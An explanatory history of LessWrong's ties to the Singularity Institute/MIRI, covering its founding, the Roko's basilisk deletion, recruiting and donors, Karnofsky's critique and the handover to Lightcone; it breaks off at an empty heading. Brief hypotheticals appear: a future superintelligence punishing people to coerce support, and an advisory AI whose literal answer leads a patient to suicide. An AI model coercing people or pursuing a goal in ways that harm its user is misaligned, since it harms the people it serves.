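# LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

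## How the Singularity Institute started and supported LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum where people write and argue about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, opened it in February 2009 while working for the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that hoped to make smarter-than-human AI safe and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky was the forum's main author in its early years, and it existed largely because of the Institute, but when he opened it he banned discussion of the Institute's subject, smarter-than-human AI.

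The Institute is more than eight years older than the forum. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that draws on tax forms, archived web pages and mailing lists, Yudkowsky founded it with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. On its tax forms, the Institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. In 2007 the Institute rewrote that purpose to include fostering a research community. A public forum on reasoning fits the later wording much better than the earlier one.

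The Singularity Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. Its founders had used "singularity" to mean a point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and the future stops being predictable. Some LessWrong users had complained that the word led outsiders to confuse the Institute with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and with Singularity University, a separate organisation. The Institute had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University in December 2012. In April 2013 it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research.

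### Why an AI institute paid for essays on reasoning

Before LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued about AI on SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence and related subjects that began in 2000. He often lost patience there. According to the LessWrong wiki, he tried and failed to teach his correspondents Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, and then withdrew to do research on his own. When that research went more slowly than he wanted, he began teaching the skills he thought it required. He planned to return to research once there was a community that could keep finding and training AI safety researchers.

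Evidence from the time supports part of this account, although it is a tidy one that the forum's own users wrote years later. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list in April 2003 that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract them. So he was planning to recruit people through writing about rationality almost six years before LessWrong opened.

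The Institute's research problem helps explain why Yudkowsky put so much weight on reasoning. He wanted to know how an AI could rewrite its own code and still keep its original goals. Standard theories of rational choice fail when an agent has to reason about changing the part of itself that does the reasoning. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is another obstacle. It implies that a consistent proof system of reasonable strength cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. Yudkowsky thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in working out which theorem was worth proving. Nobody had a self-improving AI to experiment on either, so newcomers to the problem had to rely mostly on arguments and be good at judging them.

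Yudkowsky has also given persuasion as a reason. In 2011 he said that he had spent several years failing to get other people involved before he accepted that he had to go back and explain the basics. People needed to understand scope insensitivity, for instance, which is the tendency to care barely more about a problem when it affects many more people. He argued that without such ideas they would always prefer a charity with more immediate emotional appeal to one that did AI research. He added that the Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining these ideas. He gave no figures to support this, and he was not a neutral judge of his own essays.

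Most of the explaining took place on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky became one of its two principal contributors. His posts there on probability, cognitive biases, language, ethics and AI grew into the long series known as the Sequences, which he completed in April 2009. One late instalment explains his motives. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect*, part of a project in which users reread the old essays together, dates it to 7 February 2009 and summarises the cause behind Yudkowsky's work as a future much better than the present. Friendly AI was his means to that future. He wrote that because it was an unsolved problem, working on it required ordinary human rationality as well as formal theory. He had left this cause out of an earlier essay about having something to protect because naming it would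 have spoiled a point meant to hold for any cause.

### Who supplied the writing, the servers and the money

The Institute's clearest contribution was Yudkowsky's working time. MIRI's own book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), which collects their arguments about how suddenly AI might improve itself, describes him as a MIRI research fellow. LessWrong's first content was his posts from Overcoming Bias. The Institute, then abbreviated SIAI, listed the forum among its accomplishments for 2009 and called it "a key venue for SIAI recruitment", in a passage that Timelines reproduces. This suggests that the Institute did not regard the forum as just Yudkowsky's hobby, though the Timelines chronology doesn't record how many of his paid hours went into it.

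Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, can also claim a part in LessWrong's origins. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts the launch of Overcoming Bias as part of the group's outreach and calls the blog a seed for LessWrong. Hanson was a research associate of the group. According to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, an early snapshot of the blog lists 21 contributors, including Bostrom and Sandberg. The group may also have influenced the plans for LessWrong. When the test version went live on 26 February 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that he had revised the division of labour between the two sites in discussion with "Robin" and "Nick", presumably Bostrom.

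Oxford is much less likely to have funded LessWrong. Sandberg describes the early years as short of funds, with only three salaried researchers besides the director, and he doesn't mention paying for LessWrong in his passage on the blog.

Trike Apps, a software firm, provided the servers and the software, which it adapted from Reddit's open-source code. John_Maxwell (2013) thanked the firm for "creating & maintaining Less Wrong" in *System Administrator Appreciation Day*, and remarked that users mostly mentioned Trike when they wanted to report a bug or request a feature. Nobody in the thread mentions whether Trike charged for the work or donated it.

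The only direct statement about funding is on the LessWrong wiki's *Administration* page, which has the entry "Financial support: MIRI" and credits Trike with the core web hosting. The page includes the address lesserwrong.com, which was registered on 30 May 2017, so its editors were describing the site more than eight years after the launch. They were also unsure who owned the wiki and the code repository, and put question marks beside both owners. The entry is good evidence that MIRI was paying for something by 2017, but weaker evidence that it was doing so in 2009.

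It gives no sum for LessWrong, and neither does the Institute's chronology. Its 2009 entries include a theft of $118,803 by two former employees but not the cost of the forum. Much of that cost was probably Yudkowsky's salary, which would not appear in a budget line for a website.

Moderation began with Yudkowsky and Hanson. In *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, the announcement of 5 March 2009, Yudkowsky opened posting to anyone who had earned 20 points of karma, the score that users give one another by voting. He named himself and Hanson as administrators who could waive the requirement, and asked people to contact him first. Hanson did not work for the Institute, so an outsider nominally shared control, but in practice the requests went to Yudkowsky, who was the Institute's employee. Other users later took on some of the moderation. Timelines cites announcements by Kaj Sotala in 2014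 and Nancy Lebovitz in 2015 that they had banned users for abusive voting.

### The ban on the Institute's own subject

By early 2009, talk of the singularity had crowded out many other topics on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated it through November and December 2008. On 9 February, Yudkowsky declared a pause on the topic of about two months, which he carried over to the new site, LessWrong. Users there were to avoid discussing the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work) until the end of April 2009. According to the site's "About" page, the aim was to prevent topic drift while the community established itself.

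Users joked about the rule by referring to "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and, as the LessWrong wiki records, sometimes to "The Institute that Must Not be Named". The joke depends on readers knowing which organisation was behind the forum, so it is evidence that they did. It is weaker evidence of how openly the site displayed the Institute's name.

They also enforced the rule on one another. When one commenter listed several disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI, another replied that the subject was off limits until May and the thread should stop. Somebody proposed a sister site, running on the same software, for discussing AI and the singularity. Anna Salamon, another user, liked the idea because contributors there could be expected to know the material on LessWrong, while people who came to LessWrong for rationality would not need to know about AI. One commenter objected that a strict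 ban would still stop people from mentioning AI in replies where it was clearly relevant.

The ban shows that Yudkowsky wanted readers who were interested in reasoning for its own sake before he reintroduced the Institute's cause. It is poor evidence that the forum was independent, because Yudkowsky worked for the Institute, imposed the ban himself, and set its end date from the start. His theory of recruitment required something like this sequence, since people were supposed to learn the basics before they met the advanced arguments.

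### The deletion of Roko's post

Yudkowsky used the same authority far more bluntly the following year. On 23 July 2010 a user named Roko argued that, to give people a motive to help in advance, a benevolent future superintelligence might punish those who had known about the dangers facing humanity but had not given all they could. People who had heard the argument would be the most likely targets, so it became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

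Roko meant this as a criticism of Yudkowsky's proposal for the goals of a safe AI, and he concluded that nobody should build an AI on those lines. He also reported that one person at the Institute had had terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky replied in the thread, partly in capital letters. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk* page, which quotes the reply, he called Roko an idiot and said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving a distant superintelligence any reason to carry out such a threat. He then deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the topic from the site for several years.

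Some users wanted the post restored. They argued that almost any censorship could be justified as slightly lowering the risk from AI, and that nobody could estimate such an effect well enough to know even whether it was positive. They thought the harm from deletion was much more predictable, because it made the community look paranoid and could only hurt the cause it was supposed to protect. Others answered that the post had distressed people and that this was reason enough to remove it.

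The angriest protest came later, from a user called waitingforgodel. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, waitingforgodel reported having promised to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% each time a moderator censored something, by sending emails in support of a harmful law. Yudkowsky had now made a new deletion, and waitingforgodel reported carrying out the threat. Most commenters were horrified. One multiplied the figure by the world's population and got about 6,790 expected deaths in return for one blog post. Opinions on the original ban were more mixed. One reader who had never seen the forbidden argument was pleased that Yudkowsky had removed it, several who had seen it wished they had not, and another who had read it found it merely silly. One commenter considered the threat from a future AI extremely unlikely but the distress among readers well attested. That commenter thought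 the distress might justify the censorship, but found the case for it unconvincing on the whole.

Yudkowsky explained himself on Reddit, in a comment the LessWrong wiki reproduces at length. He admitted that he had "very foolishly" shouted at Roko, but denied ever thinking Roko was right. He worried that some unknown variant of the idea might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up because he thought reading about the idea could do nobody any good. He had been indignant that Roko, believing he had found an idea harmful to anyone who heard it, had immediately published it on the internet.

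The explanation is a fair answer to the charge that he believed in the basilisk, but a weaker one to the users who worried about the precedent. A rule against ideas that might be harmful in some form nobody has yet thought of leaves nearly everything to the moderator's judgement. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if he had known how the affair would escalate. The ban drew attention to the argument while preventing users from explaining on LessWrong that most of them rejected it. For several years the main account of the affair was on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong. RationalWiki's editors took the deletion as a sign that LessWrong users believed Roko.

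Yudkowsky appears to have suppressed the post on his own, though some commenters blamed the Institute. He wrote in the first person, and neither his comment in the thread nor his later explanation mentions a decision by the Institute's president or board. The distinction made little practical difference to users who disagreed with him. One critic of the censorship advised waitingforgodel to argue peacefully for a new policy as long as the moderators allowed it, and to leave the site if they stopped allowing it.

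## How LessWrong brought the Institute researchers, donors and critics

The Singularity Institute began recruiting on LessWrong before the ban on discussing AI expired. In spring 2009, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers* invited readers to spend the summer in the San Francisco Bay Area working on AI risk. A note exempted the post from the ban because summer was close. Anna Salamon screened the applications.

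Fifteen LessWrong users spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara. In December 2009 Salamon asked for more people in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. The Institute would cover room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no other stipend. Fellows could work on decision theory, write academic papers about AI risk, or improve the LessWrong wiki and write good posts for the site. So the Institute was offering to support people partly to write for LessWrong, and its accounts would not show this as spending on a website.

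Salamon wanted people who could get things done, seriously aspired to rationality, and were passionate about reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Applicants sent a short email explaining their interest and skills. She told people who held back because they doubted their own ability, "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it." She believed that more than one brilliant person had never written for that reason.

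Some readers blamed their doubts on a recruiting document Yudkowsky had written in about 2002, which left them thinking the Institute wanted only donors and exceptional programmers. Yudkowsky answered that the document described the team that would eventually write the AI, not everyone who might work for the Institute. He added that Salamon could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could. One commenter whom the document had put off reported applying that day. A Swedish software developer, who had used five weeks of holiday to join the summer group, had also worried about not being talented enough. The developer was now back at the Institute's house and apparently had a job lined up nearby, partly to donate some of the salary. These favorable accounts came from people who had chosen to come back, in a thread meant to attract applicants, so they are better evidence that the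 route existed than that it suited most people who tried it.

At one point in the thread, Salamon counted 19 emails. The Institute repeated the call on 19 May 2010, offering stays of one week to three months with flights, room and board included. This time it asked especially for people who had worked in start-ups or were good at creating communities. Both calls also favoured applicants who differed from the typical LessWrong user, which suggests that the Institute already saw a drawback to hiring from one forum. For people who could not leave work or school, *MIRI Call for Volunteers* (2010) offered tasks to do from home, such as proofreading the Institute's publications and promoting LessWrong.

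### Two readers who became executive director

Luke Muehlhauser told Anissimov in *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser* that he studied psychology at university, found that he learned better on his own, and wrote dozens of articles for his blog and for LessWrong. He started at the Institute in April 2011 as an intern on the Visiting Fellows programme. He helped to organise a one-week "minicamp" on rationality, taught at a nine-week one, and published a website for academics about the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself.

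In August Yudkowsky asked LessWrong readers to help pay for a permanent job for Muehlhauser. He told them that the Institute desperately needed someone besides himself who could write about cognitive science, and guessed that regular readers had already thought of Muehlhauser. The Institute hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow in September and made him executive director in November, though he had no management experience. Within hours of becoming director he was asking LessWrong users for questions about the organisation, as he recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. His writing for LessWrong was a large part of his qualification for the research job, as Yudkowsky had said publicly before the Institute hired him.

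Nate Soares took longer. By his own account, LessWrong kept turning up in his search results in late 2012, while he was relearning mathematics and learning to write. He also heard about new chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky was publishing online, and remembered enjoying Yudkowsky's essays on quantum physics. He then read the Sequences.

A year later, in December 2013, he attended his first MIRI workshop while still working at Google. MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards, according to *Taking the reins at MIRI* (Soares, 2015). In a little over a year as a research fellow, he wrote a dozen papers, half of them as primary author. He succeeded Muehlhauser in June 2015, and his publisher's page, *Nate Soares* (Hachette), now describes him as MIRI's president.

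LessWrong got him interested, and a workshop led to the job. By then MIRI was recruiting this way. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser mentions that the staff's regular tasks included contacting technical people who might want to come to a workshop. Muehlhauser and Soares are the most successful examples, so they are a poor guide to how often readers who applied got a job.

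### How much of CFAR's work was recruiting

In 2012 the Institute spun off the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. Muehlhauser wrote that year that he had argued to colleagues, among other things, that they needed to improve their own rationality and work out how to create better rationalists. He did not present CFAR as a way to find employees.

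In October 2021, a LessWrong user guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon, who was then at CFAR, replied that this had been true for the previous few years but no longer was.

According to a former staff member, most of CFAR's effort from 2015 to 2018 went into things other than recruiting for MIRI, though it ran a summer programme to steer promising people towards MIRI and its staff looked out for such people at ordinary workshops. From 2018 to 2020, the staff member said, CFAR put increasing effort into AIRCS, a series of workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, where staff were keen to find people for MIRI's projects. Salamon explained that MIRI had paid the workshops' direct expenses and lent researchers to help run them because it needed to hire for particular research programmes. MIRI had since discontinued those programmes, so it no longer had that reason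 to sponsor the workshops.

The 60% figure is an impression, not a count of hours or hires. But Salamon accepted it, and she had little reason to exaggerate how much her own organisation had served another.

### Which donors came through the site

The Institute had wealthy supporters before LessWrong existed. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched gifts of up to $100,000 in a drive that ended in February 2006, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia article. LessWrong opened three years later, so it cannot have brought him in.

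The Institute promoted its later fundraising drives on LessWrong. One, in December 2010, was named after its backers, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, and offered to match donations up to $125,000. Another, in summer 2011, matched donations up to the same amount until 31 August. Donors had given $31,000 when Yudkowsky made his appeal for Muehlhauser, in which he asked readers to put "Luke" in the comment field of their donation. Shortly afterwards, Anissimov, interviewing Muehlhauser for the Institute, said the drive had raised $250,000, the amount it would have produced if donors had given the full $125,000 and the backers had matched it. Yudkowsky's appeal may have helped, but the total doesn't show how much came from LessWrong readers.

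Tallinn is a less clear case than Thiel. In May 2011 he discussed the Institute with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends some to donors. In the edited transcript, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn credits the Institute with first bringing the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. He doesn't credit LessWrong, though he cited one of its essays in an email a few days later.

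This donor also had reservations about the Institute. He thought the chance of people dying in an AI disaster was at least 10%, and he vouched for the intelligence of the Institute's staff. But he admitted he knew little about their research output, said he would like to see them try to build safety tools, and thought they seemed to have enough money for their existing work.

The best evidence that ordinary readers donated is their own comments. In August 2010, one reader answered a critical post, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, with a list of reasons for giving. This donor had an upper-middle-class income and had provided more than 3% of the Institute's operating costs for the year, which would be at least $16,000 if those costs were close to the 2009 budget of $541,080. One of the listed reasons was that the Institute was "providing a tribe like LessWrong". The donor still thought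 the Institute would very likely fail, and had chosen it only after ruling out everything else. Such comments show that some readers gave substantial sums, but they are weaker evidence that the site caused the gifts, since people already worried about AI had good reason to join the site.

### Readers' doubts in 2010

The writer of that critical post was apparently also a donor. The writer could follow many of the arguments on LessWrong but could not tell whether they rested on anything except one another, and called them "a castle in the air". The writer also asked what data lay behind the probability estimates, why no third party had examined the reasoning, and why well-known AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky were not alarmed enough to signal their support.

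Yudkowsky replied with a reading list, starting with his debate with Hanson, and asked other users to find the links because he was busy preparing for the Singularity Summit. He argued that suspending judgement was not a realistic policy, and that someone who was unsure should estimate a probability and act on it. He thought scientists would not review the Institute's work because they would gain no prestige from reading such long arguments. The reading list was a reasonable answer to someone who had not yet studied the case. His remark about prestige explained why outsiders had not checked the case, but did not help readers judge it. The thread grew to more than 500 comments.

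*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), by a graduate student in pure mathematics, raised concerns about Yudkowsky's effect on clever people who had not yet made up their minds. Yudkowsky had said that he did not yet know of anyone else who could take over the project, and that if a meteorite killed him, a colleague would have to watch for another Eliezer Yudkowsky. The student thought outsiders would hear this as a claim to be more valuable than almost anyone alive, find it incredible, and dismiss the whole subject of existential risk. The student therefore thought donations to the Institute did harm on balance, and advised readers to withhold them until staff took care to avoid such claims. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Institute, thought its overall effect was positive.

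Several commenters thought the criticism too mild. One called the treatment of Roko, only weeks earlier, an extreme public relations disaster. Another compared LessWrong with published checklists for identifying cults and found that it met several of the criteria. A third went through the same lists, concluded that the site was probably not a cult, and offered to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky's salary turned out to be far above the norm for similar nonprofits. A reader then found in the Institute's tax filing that his salary was $88,610 in 2008.

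In February 2014 the student added a note partly retracting the post, saying that it had relied on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the Institute and that its criticisms did not apply to MIRI in 2014. The student still considered the concerns legitimate, but less important than they had seemed in 2010.

### Karnofsky's critique

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. He gave his full reasons in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He explained that he was posting it only on LessWrong because everyone who would be interested would see it there.

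Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make a Friendly AI safely. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched on its AI, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument that the AI's goals were good for humanity. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

Karnofsky also thought the Institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data, and reports the answer to a person. An "agent" makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, but doesn't drive the car. He argued that nearly all existing software can run as a tool, so people should expect advanced AI to work that way too, and that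 a very capable tool could help them design a safe agent later. In his view, the Institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by concentrating on agents.

His remaining objection to the theory was that the Institute's scenario depended on too many separate assumptions. If specialised programs kept improving, people might have far better ways of thinking about the problem by the time general AI arrived, which would make the Institute's existing work useless.

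Much of Karnofsky's case against the Institute as an organisation concerned LessWrong. The Institute's core staff seemed to him to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on AI theory. Interview notes from February of the previous year, published by Open Philanthropy (2011), partly support him: Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books, though several colleagues were working on academic papers. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he did not think they showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, just as good essays about basketball would not prove that the writer could play. He wanted to see impressive achievements or endorsements.

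He suspected that the Institute's confidence in its own rationality made it too selective, so that it hired and listened to people who already shared its assumptions. This is a serious worry about recruiting through LessWrong in particular, because readers who had learned from Yudkowsky's essays how to weigh arguments were probably more likely than other capable people to find his arguments about AI convincing.

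Karnofsky also criticised the Institute over a 2009 theft that cost it more than a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that withholding donations would probably help the Institute's mission more than giving. But he promised to read up to 50,000 words of any reply it authorised.

### The replies and what changed

Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools on 12 June 2012. He thought that a tool powerful enough to be useful would need much the same mathematics as an agent, and the same specialists to check it. Its designers would have to define what counts as a good report, and a plausible definition could go badly wrong. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible, and the AI accurately reports that the patient will soon die of it. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also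 noted that much software acts without human approval, including stock-trading programs and the stability control in cars.

The example weakens the idea that a program is harmless because it only gives advice. It does not show that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent, and Karnofsky still thought the Institute's approach was riskier.

Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (July 2012) conceded much of the criticism of the organisation but defended the time spent on LessWrong. A serious research team, he wrote, would need at least a few million dollars a year and a group of concerned people large enough to include some outstanding mathematicians. The Institute had neither, so it had concentrated on building a movement through LessWrong, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and the Singularity Summit. Karnofsky had enjoyed the three achievements Muehlhauser listed (the Sequences,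 the novel and the Summit) but did not find them sufficient. He thought an organisation with such a broad mission had to meet a higher standard, because donors had fewer definite results by which to judge it.

Some readers were also unconvinced. One asked how donors could know they were not just paying for more movement-building. Another summarised the reply as a claim that nobody else was better suited to the job and that the Institute needed more money to improve.

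Muehlhauser had already begun to reorganise the Institute when Karnofsky's post appeared, so the post did not cause most of the changes. In a comment on the post, he wrote that since September 2011 the Institute had gained a working donor database, monthly progress reports and a strategic plan, and that three or four people now regularly checked its bank accounts. He also wrote that when he arrived as an intern, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. Yudkowsky thought the improvements had depended on more money. Muehlhauser disagreed, because many of them were in a beginner's guide to running nonprofits and cost very little, and he blamed their earlier absence on "a gap in general rationality".

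Readers pressed for more, and one said that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without an independent audit. Muehlhauser answered that he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the books, and he invited donors to earmark gifts for the purpose. Another reader offered to look for free help through contacts at the accounting firm Deloitte.

The Timelines chronology credits Muehlhauser with making the Institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors before he left in 2015. Karnofsky was still asking questions in October 2013, when he discussed MIRI's strategy with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky and wanted to know exactly what each staff member was doing.

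## How control passed to Lightcone and what MIRI kept

According to Oliver Habryka, who rebuilt LessWrong in 2017 and now runs it, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI stopped maintaining the forum around 2012, while Muehlhauser was reorganising the Institute. In a funding application on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, Habryka wrote that programming and moderation dwindled until 2015. By 2016 the site was "basically dead", with about 25% of the activity of its peak, which he puts in 2015. If he has the year right, LessWrong stayed busy for some three years after MIRI began to neglect it, so neglect alone doesn't explain why people left so suddenly.

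Scott Alexander, a blogger who had been one of the site's best-known authors, gave other reasons. He thought Yudkowsky had a talent for making decision theory, metaphysics and self-help feel like parts of one philosophy. When other people wrote about the same things, readers wondered why the board was full of subjects that didn't interest them. One user also exploited the karma system to harass political opponents, and the moderators lacked the tools to stop it. The better writers moved to their own blogs, Tumblr or Facebook, so the newcomers who kept arriving at LessWrong found mostly other newcomers.

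A user called Alexandros complained that nobody could tell who was in charge. There were three logos at the top of the page, and Yudkowsky, who had left, apparently still had a veto. Habryka agreed that this was the underlying problem, because nobody had the motivation, authority and resources to fix anything. He wrote that adding a feature as simple as posting a link to the old software meant three weeks of getting permissions and then hiring a contractor who had to learn the code, while he could build it in an afternoon on his new software.

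### The archive plan and the users' vote

According to Habryka, MIRI wanted to turn LessWrong into a read-only archive. Vaniver, a long-standing user who had been trying to organise a rescue since about 2015, described much the same plan in *Leaving beta* (2018) without attributing it to MIRI. Static pages would replace the forum, keeping the Sequences online with very little maintenance. The plan would have suited MIRI, which had decided in 2013 to do less outreach and more mathematics.

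Anna Salamon of CFAR argued that people working on AI risk needed one active forum where they could assume that everyone had read the important posts. They could then build on each other's arguments and hold each other to account for ignoring evidence. She thought they mostly talked past one another because the discussion was scattered over many blogs. Habryka quoted her argument at length when he explained why he had taken on the work.

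Vaniver was not a web developer, and progress was slow until Habryka joined in 2017. Habryka had put off helping for some months because he hoped that Arbital, another website project, would solve the same problems. He wrote most of the new software, with help from Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and others. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, granted the project $80,000, and Eric Rogstad, who had helped to design the software, gave $10,000. MIRI's visible contribution was some of Vaniver's working time. The team opened the new site to the public on 20 September 2017 at the temporary address lesserwrong.com.

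It then asked established users whether the new site should move to lesswrong.com. Anyone who had at least 1,000 karma in September 2017 could vote, and the move would go ahead unless more than half of the voters rejected it. Vaniver warned that if they did, LessWrong would probably be archived. Trike, the firm that had hosted the site from the start, was struggling to keep the old code secure and wanted to stop hosting it.

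Several commenters supported moving to the new site but wanted to wait. The comment editor garbled text and broke links, so one answered "migrate later", which was not an option on the form. A San Francisco meetup organiser warned that lesswrong.com was still the group's main source of newcomers and that the new site had only just added a way to list meetups. Another voter chose to migrate because authors would no longer be able to edit their posts in an archive.

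The team reported in *LW migration announcement* (2018) that 102 of the 376 eligible users voted to migrate and 15 to archive. That is a majority of 87% on a turnout of 31%. Trike was to copy the database at 6 p.m. Pacific time on 22 March 2018, and an hour later the address would lead to the new team's server.

The voters approved the new site and the team behind it, knowing that the alternative was probably no forum at all, but they did not clearly choose Habryka as its head. Habryka has since described the vote as a choice between continuing under his management and archiving the site. In September 2017, however, he had written that Vaniver was the site's "benevolent dictator for life", and in the voting announcement Vaniver listed Habryka as one of three people doing the work.

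### From a CFAR project to a separate charity

The team that took over LessWrong from MIRI was at first a project of CFAR, an offshoot of MIRI. In 2017 the team had no legal existence of its own. CFAR was its fiscal sponsor, so it received donations on the team's behalf, which made them tax-deductible, and helped with the accounts.

The team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. In its announcement, Lightcone described LessWrong as one of several projects and advertised three jobs, only one of which was on LessWrong. The others were to help create a campus in the San Francisco Bay Area and to manage software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed largely by Jaan Tallinn, who had backed the Institute's fundraising in 2010.

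LessWrong soon accounted for a small part of the team's spending. The team spent about $10.5 million, including $1.2 million on LessWrong, in the year it did most of the renovation of Lighthaven, its conference campus in Berkeley. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, had funded much of that year's spending, and Habryka made large cuts afterwards.

He then set up his own charity, which would replace CFAR as the team's legal home, and applied for funding for it on Manifund in about 2024. Many of the staff would move with him, while others would at first stay at CFAR and work for him under contract. He planned a budget of about $2.7 million for the year after subtracting Lighthaven's expected income, with roughly half for LessWrong and related websites.

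### Which parts of LessWrong MIRI still holds

Wei Dai, another long-standing user, looked into the ownership of LessWrong after Habryka remarked, in an argument about moderation, "This is (approximately) my forum." Wei Dai found that MIRI appeared to own the domain name and to hold the licence to users' writing. Wikipedia names Lightcone as the site's owner, which is reasonable shorthand for the organisation that runs it but omits both of these. The different parts of the site have different holders:

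| Part of LessWrong | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| The address lesswrong.com | MIRI, according to Wei Dai |
| Copyright in posts and comments | The people who wrote them |
| The licence to publish them | MIRI, under the terms of use |
| The software | Lightcone, which has made the code open source |
| Servers and user accounts | Lightcone |
| Staff and moderation | Lightcone |
| Fundraising and budget | Lightcone |

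The terms of use support Wei Dai on the licence. A 2017 copy of MIRI's *Privacy Policy and Terms of Use* commits MIRI, rather than CFAR or Habryka's team, to telling users of lesswrong.com what it does with their information. A user who read the terms concluded that writers keep the copyright in their posts and comments and give MIRI permission to use them. After the relaunch, a member of the new team explained that it had kept the old terms so that everyone who wrote for the site, whenever they did so, would be under the same agreement. New users therefore kept granting the licence to MIRI after it had stopped running the site.

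Wei Dai inferred that in a serious enough dispute MIRI could find another team to run LessWrong. That seems right for the site's address, which MIRI could direct to a different server, much as the team did in March 2018. Wei Dai expected the software to be an obstacle, because MIRI would have to write its own or license some from GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site. This is probably less of a problem than it looks, because Lightcone has published its code, and the EA Forum and the Progress Forum already use it.

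The database would be harder to replace. In 2018 Trike gave the new team all of it, including private messages and email addresses. Without similar help from Lightcone, a new operator could probably recover public posts and comments but not people's accounts. It would also need moderators, and more than $1 million a year if it spent what Lightcone does on the site. Some users would presumably follow Habryka's team to another address. MIRI's rights would be most useful if Lightcone closed the forum or tried to sell it. They give MIRI little say in ordinary moderation disputes, because taking back the address would do far more damage than most moderators' decisions.

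### Whether Habryka can dismiss Lightcone's board

Wei Dai also found that Lightcone's filings with the State of California describe a nonprofit with a single "member", Habryka, who chooses a board of one to three directors. A member in this sense is somewhat like a voting shareholder. Wei Dai concluded that one person controlled the organisation that ran LessWrong, but found this less worrying because MIRI had the power to bring in another team.

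Habryka replied that Lightcone had an ordinary board of three, made up of himself, Vaniver and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He had appointed the other two but did not believe he had sole control. Wei Dai pointed out that the bylaws give the sole member "the exclusive right to remove a director, with or without cause". Habryka answered with another passage, under which the directors are themselves the members, so the three of them would have to vote on any removal.

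Wei Dai accepted this, apologised and corrected the original post, but then checked the document again with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google AI model, and found that Habryka had left out the beginning of the sentence. Under the full sentence, the directors become the members only if the existing member and any successors die, resign or become incapacitated and nobody has named a replacement. Until then, Habryka is the only member. Vaniver and Kokotajlo could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could remove them from the board and reappoint himself.

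Habryka said he had not known this. When he invited the other two to join the board, he had sent them a document describing their power to fire him, and he thought such clear statements had probably given them that power formally. But he admitted that Lightcone might not have followed the right legal procedure, and he wanted to fix the mistake if so. Wei Dai suggested that Habryka either resign as member, which would trigger the emergency rule, or name all three directors as his successors and then resign. Habryka thought he could just amend the bylaws to make the other two directors members as well, and promised to look into it that week or the next.

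The exchange took place in November 2025 or later, since Google released Gemini 3 Pro that month. Habryka doesn't say in the thread that he has made the change. His surprise is believable, given what he had told his directors, but good intentions would not protect them in a real conflict. Under the bylaws as they stood, the board could overrule him on LessWrong only if he let it.

### Lightcone's money

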